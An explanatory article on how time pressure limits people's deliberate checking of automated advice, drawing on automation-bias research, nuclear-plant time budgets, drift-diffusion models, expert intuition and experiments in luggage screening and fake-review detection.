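# Time pressure and deliberate human oversight of automated advice

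## What deliberative oversight is and what counts as a split-second decision

Automated advice is a recommendation, alert or classification that a machine gives to a person who may accept or reject it. In deliberative oversight, the person checks this advice by weighing reasons and evidence before acting, rather than merely approving the advice or reacting to it. Hospitals and armies rely on people to do this because the machines make mistakes, but some decisions leave very little time for checking.

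A driver is travelling at 100 kilometres an hour when the car's collision warning sounds. The car covers about 28 metres every second, so if an obstacle is 60 metres ahead, the driver has roughly two seconds to hear the warning, understand it and get a foot on the brake. Whether the sensor is prone to false alarms is a reasonable question, but the driver has no time to consider it then.

A radiologist is usually better placed to question automated advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a radiologist whose software labels a lung nodule as benign, which would mean sending the patient home without follow-up. The radiologist can see that the nodule has irregular, spiky edges and that the patient has smoked heavily, both established warning signs. Given a few minutes, the radiologist can look again, compare an older scan and overrule the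 software.

### Approving, stopping, or neither

Automated advice may come from a neural network or from a few fixed rules. The European Data Protection Supervisor's guide, *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), covers both. An alarm's silence can also work as advice, since people tend to take it as a sign that nothing is wrong. What happens if the person does nothing matters more for time pressure than the kind of advice they receive.

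Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human involvement by its causal role in a decision. A person who must approve each action is a gate, because the process yields no decision without them. A person who can only prevent or change the result is a switch, because the process runs to its end by default. One car can contain both arrangements, as well as a third that leaves the driver no chance to intervene. It may wait for the driver to confirm a lane change (a gate), choose a route around traffic that the driver can override (a switch), and brake in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct it, though somebody may have adjusted the braking thresholds beforehand.

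Engineers have long ranked automation on a scale by Sheridan and Verplank, where these positions are neighbouring steps. In the version in PetroWiki, an encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, the computer at step 5 acts if the human approves, at step 6 acts unless the human disapproves, and at step 7 acts and then informs the human. Baum and Laux object that the scale treats the move from approval to veto as just another step, when in their view it changes the kind of role the person has.

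Replacing required approval with a veto matters most when time runs out, because it changes the outcome of every case in which the supervisor is still deciding. If an action needs approval, the delay blocks it, whether or not it was a good one. If the supervisor can only veto the action, the delay lets it go ahead.

The usual names for these positions are human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, defines them for weapons. In the loop means that a human must authorise force, on the loop means that a human supervises the system and can override it, and out of the loop means that no human authorises, supervises or intervenes. *Humanwashing* (2026) fairly objects that these terms convey little about actual control. A friend who keeps you in the loop is only informing you, whereas an engineer's control loop is a path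 that returns to its starting point. Somebody who only receives copies of the alerts is in the loop in the friend's sense.

A person's position in the process does not show that they are thinking. Baum and Laux point out that someone who clicks "approve" on every case without real judgement does not become an overseer by doing so. They also reserve the word "oversight" for the corrective role, because an approver is part of the process and may lack the distance to supervise it. That definition seems too strict for questions about time. One of their own examples is a judge who weighs a computer's risk score against the rest of the case, and that judge is an approver who deliberates. People in either role can deliberate if they have the time and something to check the advice against.

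### Noticing, understanding, testing, acting

A person may notice a piece of advice, understand what it recommends, test it against other evidence, and act on it. Only the testing is deliberation. The driver hears the warning, understands that it means braking, and brakes without testing it. The radiologist notices and understands the label, but then checks it against the shape of the nodule and the patient's history before deciding. If the radiologist skipped that check but still read the label and signed the report, the paperwork would still show a human decision.

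To test a system's advice, a person needs some evidence that does not come from that system. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care clinician who has used an early-warning system for so long that its predictions have changed the clinician's sense of what a dangerous case looks like. The clinician can still override an alert, but the judgement behind the override is no longer fully independent of the system, and a few extra minutes at the bedside would not make it independent.

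People also replace the test with something easier. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on coding agents, which are programs that write and run software over many steps. Experienced developers who supervise these agents tend to assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its automated tests. Users who face one permission request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is a position paper that relies on other people's studies, some of them self-reports, so it does not establish how common the problem is. Its more basic claim, that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, is hard to dispute.

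There is no sharp line between understanding a warning and testing it. A driver who looks up at a warning and sees brake lights has confirmed it almost instantly, which arguably counts as a check. But the driver did this by recognising a familiar scene rather than by weighing pieces of evidence against each other, so the check will fail if the scene is misleading.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

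Overreliance means following automated advice when it is wrong. Experimenters usually report it as the share of wrong recommendations that people followed. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to let advice replace one's own search for evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues use examples from aviation to illustrate the two types of error this bias produces. A pilot who follows an automated checklist and shuts down a healthy engine commits an error of commission. A pilot who lets the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alert sounded, even though the altimeter showed the drift, commits an error of omission.

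Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person never consults the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the person attends to that evidence and follows the machine anyway. More time could plausibly help with the weak form, but its effect on the strong form is less obvious.

People also make the opposite error of rejecting correct advice, often after seeing the machine make a mistake. They may do this even when the machine outperforms them. Researchers have called this disuse and, more recently, algorithm aversion.

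An assessment of oversight has to count both wrong advice that is accepted and right advice that is rejected. If it counted only the first, the ideal overseer would be one who rejects everything. Suppose a machine gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 90 of them. A person who accepts all of it makes 10 errors, all from overreliance. A more sceptical reviewer catches half of the wrong recommendations but also rejects one in ten of the right ones. That reviewer makes only 5 errors from overreliance but adds 9 by rejecting right advice, which raises the total to 14.

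Some errors often do more harm than others, but the arithmetic counts them all equally. A bank that flags a legitimate payment as fraud annoys a customer, while a missed breast cancer may kill a patient. The European Union guide uses these examples to explain why operators need to know which kind of mistake to watch for.

An experiment with clinicians shows both effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate available. This produced 560 assisted estimates. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the experts adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their own earlier judgement in 67 of these. The switch improved the estimate in 29 cases and overturned a correct judgement in 38. Those 38 cases are the "7% automation bias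 rate" that Rosbach and colleagues report. The rate is a share of all assisted estimates, so it is not comparable to an overreliance rate calculated only from cases where the AI was wrong. Overall, the experts still performed better with the AI's help.

### The time that is left for thinking

The time window for a decision runs from the event that calls for it to the last moment when an action can still change the outcome. Discretionary time is what remains of that window after subtracting the time a person needs to notice the advice, understand it minimally, and act. A split-second decision is one with no discretionary time, usually because the window is only a few seconds long.

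The window opens when the event occurs, so if a machine takes half of it to produce a recommendation, the person has the other half.

No fixed number of seconds defines a split-second decision, because some checks are quicker than others. The European Union guide compares confirming that a photograph shows a person driving with judging whether the same photograph shows a traffic offence. Five seconds might be ample for a reviewer to do the first but far too little for the second.

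Time can run short for two different reasons. Event-driven time pressure comes from the situation itself, as when defenders can't slow down an attack. The Cipher Brief article discusses weapons such as Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone, which destroys incoming Russian drones without a human approving each interception. It argues that in a mass attack, waiting for approval could lead to more deaths than using a supervised system that fires within fractions of a second under rules people have set in advance.

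Workload-driven time pressure comes from quotas, tempo or the number of cases per reviewer, all of which an organisation could change. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of support. Clerks could reject the algorithm's choice. Early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* suggest that they rarely did so, in just under 1 in 100 cases, mostly because they lacked the time to consider decisions in detail. No file needed a decision within seconds, but the clerks had too many of them.

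That figure may not be due only to time pressure. The clerks also feared repercussions if a supervisor later questioned an override, and according to the European Union guide, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A very accurate algorithm would also produce a low override rate, so the rate alone does not show that the clerks were missing errors.

The two kinds of pressure can feel the same to the reviewer. Social media moderators get only seconds to judge a post that an automated filter has flagged, not much longer than the driver gets, but their employers could give them more time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks the approval of each decision as the strongest form of human control and also the slowest, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when volume is high. One remedy it lists is managing the workload so that people can deliberate.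 This is sensible advice for a job centre, but it can't help a driver two seconds from impact. Many workplaces have both kinds of pressure. For example, a nurse may have too many patients and also have one who is deteriorating quickly.

The cause of the shortage of time also affects what to call the resulting mistake. For Jovchevski and colleagues, automation bias requires contrary evidence that the person could realistically have recognised, so errors under an unreasonable workload can fall outside the concept. The European Union guide, drawing on earlier work about aviation, says instead that time pressure makes automation bias worse. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it also matters in practice. If a person followed wrong advice because they had no way to check it in time, telling them to be less trusting won't help, and somebody has to change the task or the schedule.

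Deliberative support tools prompt reflection before a decision, for example through a question, a checklist, a required first judgement or a forced delay. They can be useful only when a person is able to do more than ratify or react. Jovchevski and colleagues favour such tools but concede that they presuppose "at least minimal discretionary time", and do not specify how much. Without a figure, it is difficult to say whether a pilot or a claims reviewer could use one of these tools.

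## How time limits judgement: time budgets and models of fast choice

Nuclear safety engineers calculate figures of this kind before an emergency happens. If fire breaks out in a power station, operators may have to open a valve or pull a fuse by hand to protect the reactor. Engineers assess whether operators could do this in time using human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to fail at a task. The *EPRI/NRC-RES Fire Human Reliability Analysis Guidelines* (2012), written jointly by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), put the operators' whole response on one timeline.

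### The time budget

The timeline starts with the event, usually the fire or the reactor shutdown that it causes. The system time window runs from there until the action no longer helps, typically because equipment has suffered irreversible damage. Engineers calculate its length from the physics of the plant. The first part of the window is the delay, which ends when the operators acknowledge the cue for action. If the cue is an alarm that sounds when a tank runs low, the delay includes the time the tank takes to drain to that level.

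The operators then need cognition time, to detect, diagnose and decide, and execution time, to walk to the equipment, put on protective clothing and work the controls. Three equations tie these together:

time available = system time window − delay

time required = cognition time + execution time

time margin = (time available − time required) ÷ time required × 100%

An action is feasible if the time required is less than the time available. With 30 minutes available and 20 required, the margin is 10 minutes, or 50% of the time required.

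This budget has no separate entry for deliberation. Cognition time covers understanding that a gauge shows high pressure, but it also covers wondering whether the gauge is faulty. To find discretionary time, we can count only the minimum needed to understand the gauge and leave out the wondering:

D = W − N − U − A

D is discretionary time and W is the time window. N is the time from the event until the person notices the advice, including the time the machine takes to produce it. U is the minimum time needed to understand the advice, and A is the time needed to act. If D is zero or less, the person faces a split-second decision.

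In an example with invented numbers, an operator has a 30-second window and needs 3 seconds to notice an alert, 8 to understand it and 5 to act, which leaves 14 seconds. A 5-second prompt, such as asking what else the operator would expect to see if the alert were right, leaves 9 seconds to spare. A 17-second checklist overruns by 3 seconds, so an operator who completes it will act too late even if it leads to the right answer. The times for the prompt and the checklist have to include finding the evidence and answering the questions, which may take much longer than reading them.

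### Why slow operators should set the estimate

EPRI and NRC give the example of a valve that the quickest operators can set in 15 to 20 minutes. All 65 crews who tried it finished within 35 minutes, so the analyst should use 35. If a fire left 30 minutes for the job, an analyst who used 20 would accept an action that some crews couldn't complete in time. A rough upper limit is enough when there is plenty of time, as when a six-hour window and a cue at 90 minutes leave the operators four and a half hours.

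The average response time is a poor guide for the same reason. Suppose that in the invented example, a slow operator takes 16 seconds to notice, understand and act, but the average operator takes only 10. Adding the 17-second checklist brings the average to 27 seconds, which is within the 30-second limit. But if response times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, about 16% of responses will exceed the limit, compared with practically none with the 5-second prompt.

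A later method from the NRC, called IDHEAS-ECA, works with the full spread of times in this way. It estimates the probability that the time required exceeds the time available, assuming that people work at a normal pace. It keeps this separate from the probability that they make a mistake in their thinking or actions, which is where it counts the effects of feeling hurried. The two combine as follows:

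P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

P is the overall probability of failure, Pc is the probability of failing through a mistake, and Pt is the probability of running out of time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the checklist reduces the share of cases in which operators make a mistake from 15% to 5%. If it also makes 16% of responses late, the overall failure rate rises from 15% to about 20%.

These calculations are not only for slow emergencies. Another NRC document applies the method to a confined-space scenario in which people have 60 seconds.

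An older NRC guide, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action that succeeds once in three attempts is feasible, but a reliable action must succeed at a high rate with different crews and under somewhat varying conditions. Under the guide, plants should rehearse the action with a randomly selected crew, then show that there is extra time for factors the rehearsal couldn't reproduce, such as smoke, a stiff valve wheel, or differences in people's memory, strength or ability to cope with a breathing mask.

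In 2004, a panel of six experts estimated how much extra time would be enough. Their answers suggested doubling the rehearsed time, so that an action taking 15 minutes in rehearsal would need 30 minutes available. The NRC later abandoned the rule it had been drafting, and in its guide it warns against treating the factor of two as a general requirement.

Still, the 14 spare seconds are also the operator's margin for a fumbled control or a misread screen, and a 5-second prompt cuts that margin to 9 seconds. Doubling the 16 seconds to 32, which is longer than the window, would be too strict here, because the 16 seconds already describe a slow operator and doubling them counts some of the variation twice. But if a designer fills all the spare time with reflection, the operator has no time left if something goes wrong.

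When a rehearsal shows that a crew can't finish in time, the NRC guide suggests changing the task, for instance by dividing it among more people or storing equipment beside the valve. Otherwise the plant should replace the manual action with other protection, such as fire barriers and automatic sprinklers. By the same reasoning, an organisation should not count a human check on automated advice as a safeguard if slow reviewers can't complete it in the time available.

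### Whether using the time pays

A check can fit into the window and still do more harm than good. It pays only if the errors it catches outweigh the correct advice that people wrongly reject because of it, plus the cost of the delay:

V = p × c × B − (1 − p) × r × H − K

- V is the average net benefit per case of adding the check.
- p is the share of recommendations that are wrong.
- c is the additional share of wrong recommendations that people catch because of the check.
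- B is the harm avoided by catching one wrong recommendation.
- r is the additional share of correct recommendations that people reject because of the check.
- H is the harm done by rejecting one correct recommendation.
- K is the average cost of the delay per case.

B, H and K have to be in the same unit, such as money or injuries. The check is worth having if V is above zero.

For the sceptical reviewer described earlier, p is 0.1, c is 0.5 and r is 0.1. If both kinds of error do one unit of harm, V is −0.04 per case, even if the delay does no harm. If following wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting correct advice, V is 0.41 before counting any harm from delay, and the same scepticism prevents much more harm than it causes.

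If the machine improves and errs in only 1% of cases, while the reviewer behaves as before, V falls to about −0.05, even with the tenfold difference in harm. The reviewer has too few errors to catch to make up for rejecting a tenth of the correct recommendations, which far outnumber the errors. Checking every case therefore becomes harder to justify as the machine improves, unless reviewers can tell which cases deserve suspicion.

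The value of c depends heavily on whether people have any independent evidence. For example, a fire in a nuclear plant can damage cables and trigger false alarms. An operator who trusts a false high-temperature alarm may shut down a pump that was working properly. EPRI and NRC expect operators to trust their instruments unless they have a compelling reason not to, but they also explain how an operator might spot a false reading. If a sensor shows a very hot reactor core while the temperatures of the water entering and leaving the core are constant, the sensor is probably wrong. This comparison takes time, which the analyst has to include in the time budget.

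More time won't help an operator check one instrument against another if both rely on the same faulty signal. The NRC guide describes a faulty pressure signal that also feeds the display showing how far the reactor's cooling water is from boiling. Both displays are then wrong, but they may look normal because they agree. An operator could spend all 14 spare seconds comparing them and become more confident without detecting the fault.

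The harm from delay also varies a lot. A minute's delay may do no harm to an insurance claim, whereas a driver who brakes a second late may hit the obstacle at a much higher speed, even if the crash isn't fatal. K can therefore be large well before the window closes. People can learn the sizes of c and r only by measuring them, and they need experiments to find out how much time reflection aids take.

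### Seconds per case

In a review office, the caseload sets how long each case gets:

seconds per case = reviewers × working seconds per reviewer ÷ number of cases

Suppose one reviewer has six productive hours a day, or 21,600 seconds. With 300 cases, each gets 72 seconds. If opening a case, understanding the machine's recommendation and recording a decision takes 16 seconds, 56 remain for thinking. With 1,200 cases, each gets 18 seconds, and 2 remain. (These numbers are invented too.)

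Unlike the operator with the 30-second alert, the reviewer with 1,200 cases can move time from one case to another. Two spare seconds per case add up to 40 minutes a day. A 17-second checklist would take more than five and a half hours if used on every case, but only 34 minutes if used on one case in ten, which just fits in the spare time. This works only if some method better than chance picks out the right tenth, and it leaves the other 1,080 cases with almost no check.

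Reviewers also have less time per case than the average during busy hours. If half of the day's cases arrive between 9 and 10 a.m. and each needs an immediate answer, the reviewer will have far less than 18 seconds for each. The NRC guide accounts for such peaks by basing staff numbers on everything people would have to do in a given fire, including tasks due at the same moment.

### Evidence that builds up to a threshold

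A time budget shows whether someone can finish, but not why a person who finishes in a hurry might be more likely to follow bad advice. The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to study quick choices between two answers, offers one explanation.

In the model, people gather evidence gradually and keep a running total. Evidence for one answer raises the total, and evidence for the other lowers it. When the total reaches an upper or lower threshold, the person gives the corresponding answer. The drift rate is the average speed at which the total moves towards the correct threshold, and it is high when a case is easy. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* explains that the process is noisy, partly because attention fluctuates. A person may therefore answer the same question differently on different occasions.

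Thresholds that are far apart represent caution, because the person needs more evidence before answering. The starting point represents bias. *Prior information use and response caution in perceptual decision-making* states that a total that starts closer to one threshold is more likely to end there. The model also includes "non-decision time" for taking in the information and preparing the response, which corresponds roughly to noticing and acting in the time budget.

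Time pressure can bring the thresholds closer together. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) reviews research on human-machine teams and concludes that people may wait for less evidence under a time limit, which makes their decisions faster and possibly less accurate.

Wrong advice can enter the model as a starting point shifted towards the wrong answer. *Cortico-subthalamic connection predicts individual differences in value-driven choice bias* uses this approach for misleading cues in a laboratory task. The probability of a correct answer is then:

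P = (1 − e^(−2v(a + z)/s²)) ÷ (1 − e^(−4va/s²))

P is the probability of a correct answer, v is the drift rate and s is the amount of noise. The correct threshold is at +a and the wrong one at −a. The starting point is z, which is zero without advice and negative when the advice is wrong. With a drift rate of 1, noise of 1 and a shift of 0.5 in the direction of the advice, accuracy comes out like this:

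| Thresholds | No advice | Wrong advice | Correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 and −2 (cautious) | 98% | 95% | 99% |
| +0.8 and −0.8 (hurried) | 83% | 47% | 97% |

These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not fitted to data. The shift is the same size in both rows, but it matters more when the thresholds are close. The cautious person starts 1.5 units from the wrong answer, and later evidence usually pulls the total back. The hurried person starts only 0.3 units from it, so a little noise can push the total to the wrong answer. Overreliance rises from about 5% to 53%, although the hurried person would have got 17% of cases wrong without any advice. The hurried person is faster, taking an average of about 0.5 units of time per decision without advice, compared with 1.9 for the cautious person.

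The advice may still be worth having. If it is right 90% of the time, the hurried person gets about 92% of all cases right, compared with 83% without it. The cautious person improves only from 98% to 99%. In this model, a deadline therefore increases both the benefit of good advice and the danger of bad advice, but an organisation that measures only overall accuracy will miss the danger. With a shift of this size, advice improves accuracy if it is right more than about 73% of the time, whatever the thresholds.

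### If advice changes how people read the evidence

Representing wrong advice as a shifted starting point is fairly optimistic, because the error enters only at the beginning and further evidence can outweigh it. Advice might instead change how people interpret the evidence as it comes in, which the model would represent as a change in the drift rate. *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation* found that a change in drift rate fitted the data better when an experiment encouraged people to lean towards or against reporting a target. The participants received no advice from a machine, so the result shows only that a bias need not be in the starting point.

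Extra time helps much less in this version. If wrong advice halves the drift rate from 1 to 0.5, accuracy is 69% with the hurried thresholds and 88% with the cautious ones, down from 98% for the cautious ones. If the person trusts the machine so much that the total drifts slightly towards the wrong answer, at a rate of −0.2, caution lowers accuracy from 42% to 31%, because the person spends the extra time accumulating support for the mistake. This resembles the strong form of automation bias.

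*Automated decision aids* offers some evidence about which version applies to machine advice. Its model of people's choices and response times suggests that they mostly treated an unreliable aid as an advisor, but treated a highly reliable aid's advice as evidence in its own right and added it directly to the total. People who reported more trust in the aid tended to do this more. If that holds more widely, a few extra seconds may help least with the machines people trust most, whose mistakes they would also least expect.

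People may be more cautious with advice from a machine than with advice from a human. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (2025), participants looked for fractures in X-rays with advice that supposedly came from either an algorithm or a human. They took longer over the algorithm's advice. In the model, higher thresholds accounted for the extra time. The experiments compared two sources of advice, so they don't show how a tight deadline would affect this extra caution.

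Time pressure may not work mainly by lowering thresholds. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Neurocomputation in Human Decision-Making Under Time Pressure*, recorded brain activity while people made a series of risky choices. They concluded that the brain speeds up under time pressure and does not suppress any particular stage of processing. Participants also took less risk. People may therefore be able to cope with some time pressure by thinking faster. It is unclear how much they can cope with when checking a machine's advice, because the task did not include any advice.

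The drift-diffusion model was built for simple decisions, such as which way a cloud of dots is moving. *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild* describes later applications of related models to air traffic control, driving and medical images. A single running total seems a reasonable approximation for a controller judging whether two aircraft will come too close. It fits less well when a reviewer has to read a file, notice that a document is missing and ask a colleague for it. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found more overreliance among people who saw advice first when time was short, but several explanations other than a shifted starting point could also account for that result.

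### Experts who don't compare options

Gary Klein, a psychologist who interviewed experienced fire commanders in the 1980s, came to a different view of fast decisions. The commanders said they rarely compared options. They recognised a situation as a familiar type, which gave them a sense of what to do, which cues mattered and what to expect next. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making.

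It includes a check. If the situation is unfamiliar or the stakes are high, the commander imagines carrying out the first plausible action. If it seems to work, the commander goes ahead, and if it doesn't, the commander adjusts it or tries the next idea. The aim is to find an action that will work, so the commander doesn't need to list the options and choose the best one.

In one of Klein's best-known cases, a lieutenant's crew was spraying water on what seemed to be an ordinary kitchen fire. The fire didn't respond as it should have, and the living room was too hot and too quiet. The lieutenant had no alternatives to compare, but he could tell that the pattern was wrong, and he ordered everyone out without knowing why. The floor collapsed soon afterwards. The main fire had been in the basement.

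Memorable rescues are a biased sample, since commanders are less likely to tell stories about withdrawing a crew for no reason. People also tend to remember their reasoning as more orderly than it was. But the account weakens the assumption that good judgement needs discretionary time. For an expert, the 8 seconds of understanding in the earlier example may already include a useful check. A tool that made the lieutenant list three options before leaving the building could have killed him. Neerincx and colleagues conclude that the effect of time pressure depends on expertise, because experts in volatile settings often develop rules of thumb that work well under uncertainty.

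The drift-diffusion model can represent part of this expertise as a faster drift, since an expert gets more information from each glance. Doubling the drift rate to 2 while keeping the hurried thresholds raises accuracy without advice from 83% to 96%. With wrong advice and the shifted starting point, accuracy rises from 47% to 70%, so the expert in this invented case still follows 3 in 10 wrong recommendations. The model leaves out the lieutenant's most useful ability, which was noticing that neither obvious answer fitted.

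### When fast judgement deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting the errors of intuition, while Klein studied its successes. In 2009 they published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, in which they looked for where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition needs a regular environment, in which the available cues indicate what will happen, and enough practice with quick, clear feedback to learn those regularities. Confidence is not a substitute for either condition, because people can feel sure of an intuition that has no basis.

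Kahneman and Klein also pointed out that professionals can be experts in one part of their job and not in another. This matters for oversight because someone can know a subject well without knowing when the machine is wrong about it. For example, a radiologist may have seen thousands of lung nodules and received biopsy results for many. That experience helps with judging a nodule that has visibly spiky edges, however the software labels it, but it helps less when the software makes a mistake on an image that looks ordinary to a human.

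Some machine errors are regular. If a car's collision warning sounds every morning under the same metal bridge, the driver soon learns to expect it, because he can see immediately that the road is empty. Nuclear plants can give operators some of this knowledge in writing. Many have tables in their fire procedures that list the instruments a given fire is most likely to affect and the alternatives to consult, so an operator can know which gauge to doubt without years of false alarms.

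Errors from a system that has learned from data can be harder to anticipate. Two images that look alike to a person may get different labels. An update may also replace a familiar weakness with a new one, so a reviewer's experience with last year's version could be misleading. The errors may still follow a pattern, such as poor results on scans from one type of machine, but somebody has to find the pattern and tell the reviewers.

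Feedback is often the weaker condition. If a bank rejects a loan applicant on a machine's advice, nobody finds out whether that person would have repaid. If a radiologist accepts a wrong benign label, the mistake may be discovered years later in another hospital. More accurate machines make the problem worse because people see fewer errors to learn from. If a system is wrong once in 100 cases and the reviewer eventually learns the outcome of one case in ten, the reviewer will see about one confirmed error in every 1,000 cases. At 20 cases a day, that is one every 50 working days, and by the time the error is confirmed the reviewer has probably forgotten what the case looked like.

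An organisation could improve on this by inserting test cases with known answers, or by sending reviewers the results of old cases in batches. That would at least give them practice at recognising errors the organisation already knows about. For a new kind of error, reviewers have to rely on their knowledge of the subject and on noticing that something in the case doesn't fit.

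## Experiments on following automated advice against the clock

If a deadline makes people settle for less evidence, they would be expected to follow a machine's advice more often when time is short, including when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this with X-rayed luggage, hotel reviews, tumour samples and simulated drone strikes. Hurried people usually perform worse, and in some experiments they give the machine's advice more weight. The evidence that they accept more wrong recommendations is much less consistent.

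### Weapons in X-ray images

*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) reports two experiments in which people screened X-ray images of luggage. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each image. Some worked alone, while others had advice from either a highly reliable system or a less reliable one. In the first experiment, participants saw the system's recommendation before they inspected the image. In the second, they inspected the image, then saw the recommendation, and then made a final decision.

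In the advice-first experiment, the shorter limit hurt performance whether or not people had automated help. In the judgement-first experiment, it hurt only the people who worked alone. Rieger and Manzey conclude that advice can reduce the damage from time pressure, but only if it comes after the person's own assessment. The comparison would have been stronger if they had randomly assigned people to one order or the other within a single experiment.

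In both experiments, people working with the machine mostly did worse than the machine would have done alone. Accepting every recommendation would have matched the machine's score, so the shortfall must come from the recommendations people rejected. They lost more by overruling correct advice than they gained by catching errors. A deadline that led them to follow the machine more often could therefore have raised their scores, but neither experiment found any benefit from time pressure.

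A later experiment, reported in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), tracked how thoroughly 45 novices searched images of bags. Participants saw each image for 0.2 seconds before it was covered, then had to move a small window over it with the mouse to see more. One group had 5 seconds per bag and the other had 10. For half of the experiment, a red or green signal showed in advance whether an automated aid had found a weapon. The aid was right 85% of the time.

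The 10-second group got 90.4% of the bags right and the 5-second group 83.7%. Most of the difference came from missed guns and knives. The 5-second group moved the window faster but still uncovered less of the bags without weapons before giving up. They also relied more on habit. Most weapons were in the same quarter of the image, and the 5-second group was 4.8 percentage points more accurate when a weapon was there than when it was elsewhere. Location made no difference to the 10-second group's accuracy.

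The rules of the task may have caused some of the misses. Participants knew that failing to answer in time counted as "no threat", so someone still searching when the time ran out would miss a weapon without having made a decision. One participant in the 5-second group never actively cleared a bag and instead waited for the time to expire.

Rieger and colleagues found no sign that hurried participants relied more on the aid, although they did rely more on where weapons usually were. The deadline had about the same effect with and without the aid on every measure. Accuracy was slightly lower with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%).

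This experiment could show little about the most dangerous kind of overreliance, believing a false all-clear. In each block of 60 bags, the aid's red signal was a false alarm in 8 of 37 cases, while its green signal missed a weapon in only 1 of 23. People searched less of a harmless bag when they had the aid, which is a reasonable response to a green signal that is right 96% of the time. But each participant saw only two false all-clears in the whole experiment, so even a large effect of the deadline on these cases would have been hard to detect.

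Other luggage and visual search experiments, which Stephen Rice and colleagues published from 2008 onwards, did find that people depended more on an aid under extreme time pressure. Rieger and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. The earlier deadlines were much tighter and may have forced people to depend on the aid. The aid in the later experiment was only moderately reliable, and people did better without it, so they had little reason to rely on it when hurried.

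Rice's title, *Automation Dependency and Performance Gains under Time Pressure*, also shows that depending on a machine is not always a mistake. In the drift-diffusion example, too, usually correct advice helped the hurried person most, although it also increased overreliance.

### Influence and agreement

Overall accuracy can't show whether people are following a machine too much or too little. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) sorts each decision into one of four groups:

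| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | Correct adherence | Detrimental adherence |
| The person overrides it | Detrimental override | Corrective override |

The overreliance rate comes from the right-hand column alone. It can include reviewers who agreed with wrong advice but weren't influenced by it, because they would have made the same mistake alone. A deadline could make this kind of agreement more common simply by making people worse at the task.

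To measure influence, researchers need to know what the person thought before seeing the advice. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, used two measures that start from a first judgement:

RAIR = times the person switched to correct advice ÷ times the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

RSR = times the person kept a correct answer ÷ times the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

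RAIR stands for relative AI reliance and RSR for relative self-reliance, and high values are good for both. Someone who always accepts the advice scores 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR, while someone who never changes their mind scores the reverse.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to distinguish right advice from wrong and act accordingly. Together, the two ratios can show whether a deadline affects that ability. RAIR would rise and RSR would fall if time pressure merely made people more compliant, but both could fall if it made them worse at telling good advice from bad.

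### Hotel reviews in 30 seconds

Haduong and Smith asked 302 online workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People are right about 55% of the time on this task, barely better than chance. For each of 24 reviews, participants gave an answer, saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their answer. They earned 50 cents for every correct final answer. For a third of the reviews, they got the money only if they answered within 30 seconds. For another third, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer.

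The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right about exactly half of them. Participants knew that it could be wrong, but not how often. The even split provided many cases of both correct and incorrect advice, but it also meant that the advice was no better than chance, and an organisation would be unlikely to use a system that inaccurate.

The time limit lowered accuracy slightly. It also lowered both RAIR and RSR in the two groups that saw explanations with the advice. In the group without explanations, RSR fell but RAIR hardly changed. Haduong and Smith conclude that stressed participants relied more on the AI, and one participant did admit that they "just went with it" when the timer was running.

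Greater reliance can't by itself explain a fall in RAIR, because a lower RAIR means people are keeping more of their own wrong answers when the machine is right. The averages are more consistent with people getting worse at telling good advice from bad, or making up their minds too early. Even this is uncertain, because in the statistical models the pressure condition predicted accuracy but neither reliance measure. The type of explanation predicted RSR, and participants' trust in the AI adviser predicted both measures.

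The timer most clearly affected how long people took. They spent an average of 20 seconds on a review with the 30-second limit and 30 seconds without it, so they left about 10 seconds of their allowed time unused. Haduong and Smith attribute this to anxiety about missing the bonus. For at least some participants, then, the deadline cut thinking time by more than it had to, and an organisation that estimates discretionary time from the formal limit may overestimate how much of it people will use.

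The threat of losing money made participants take 40% longer over their first answer and 10% longer to consider the advice, but their accuracy barely changed. Most people can't spot a fake hotel review, so the extra time did little to help.

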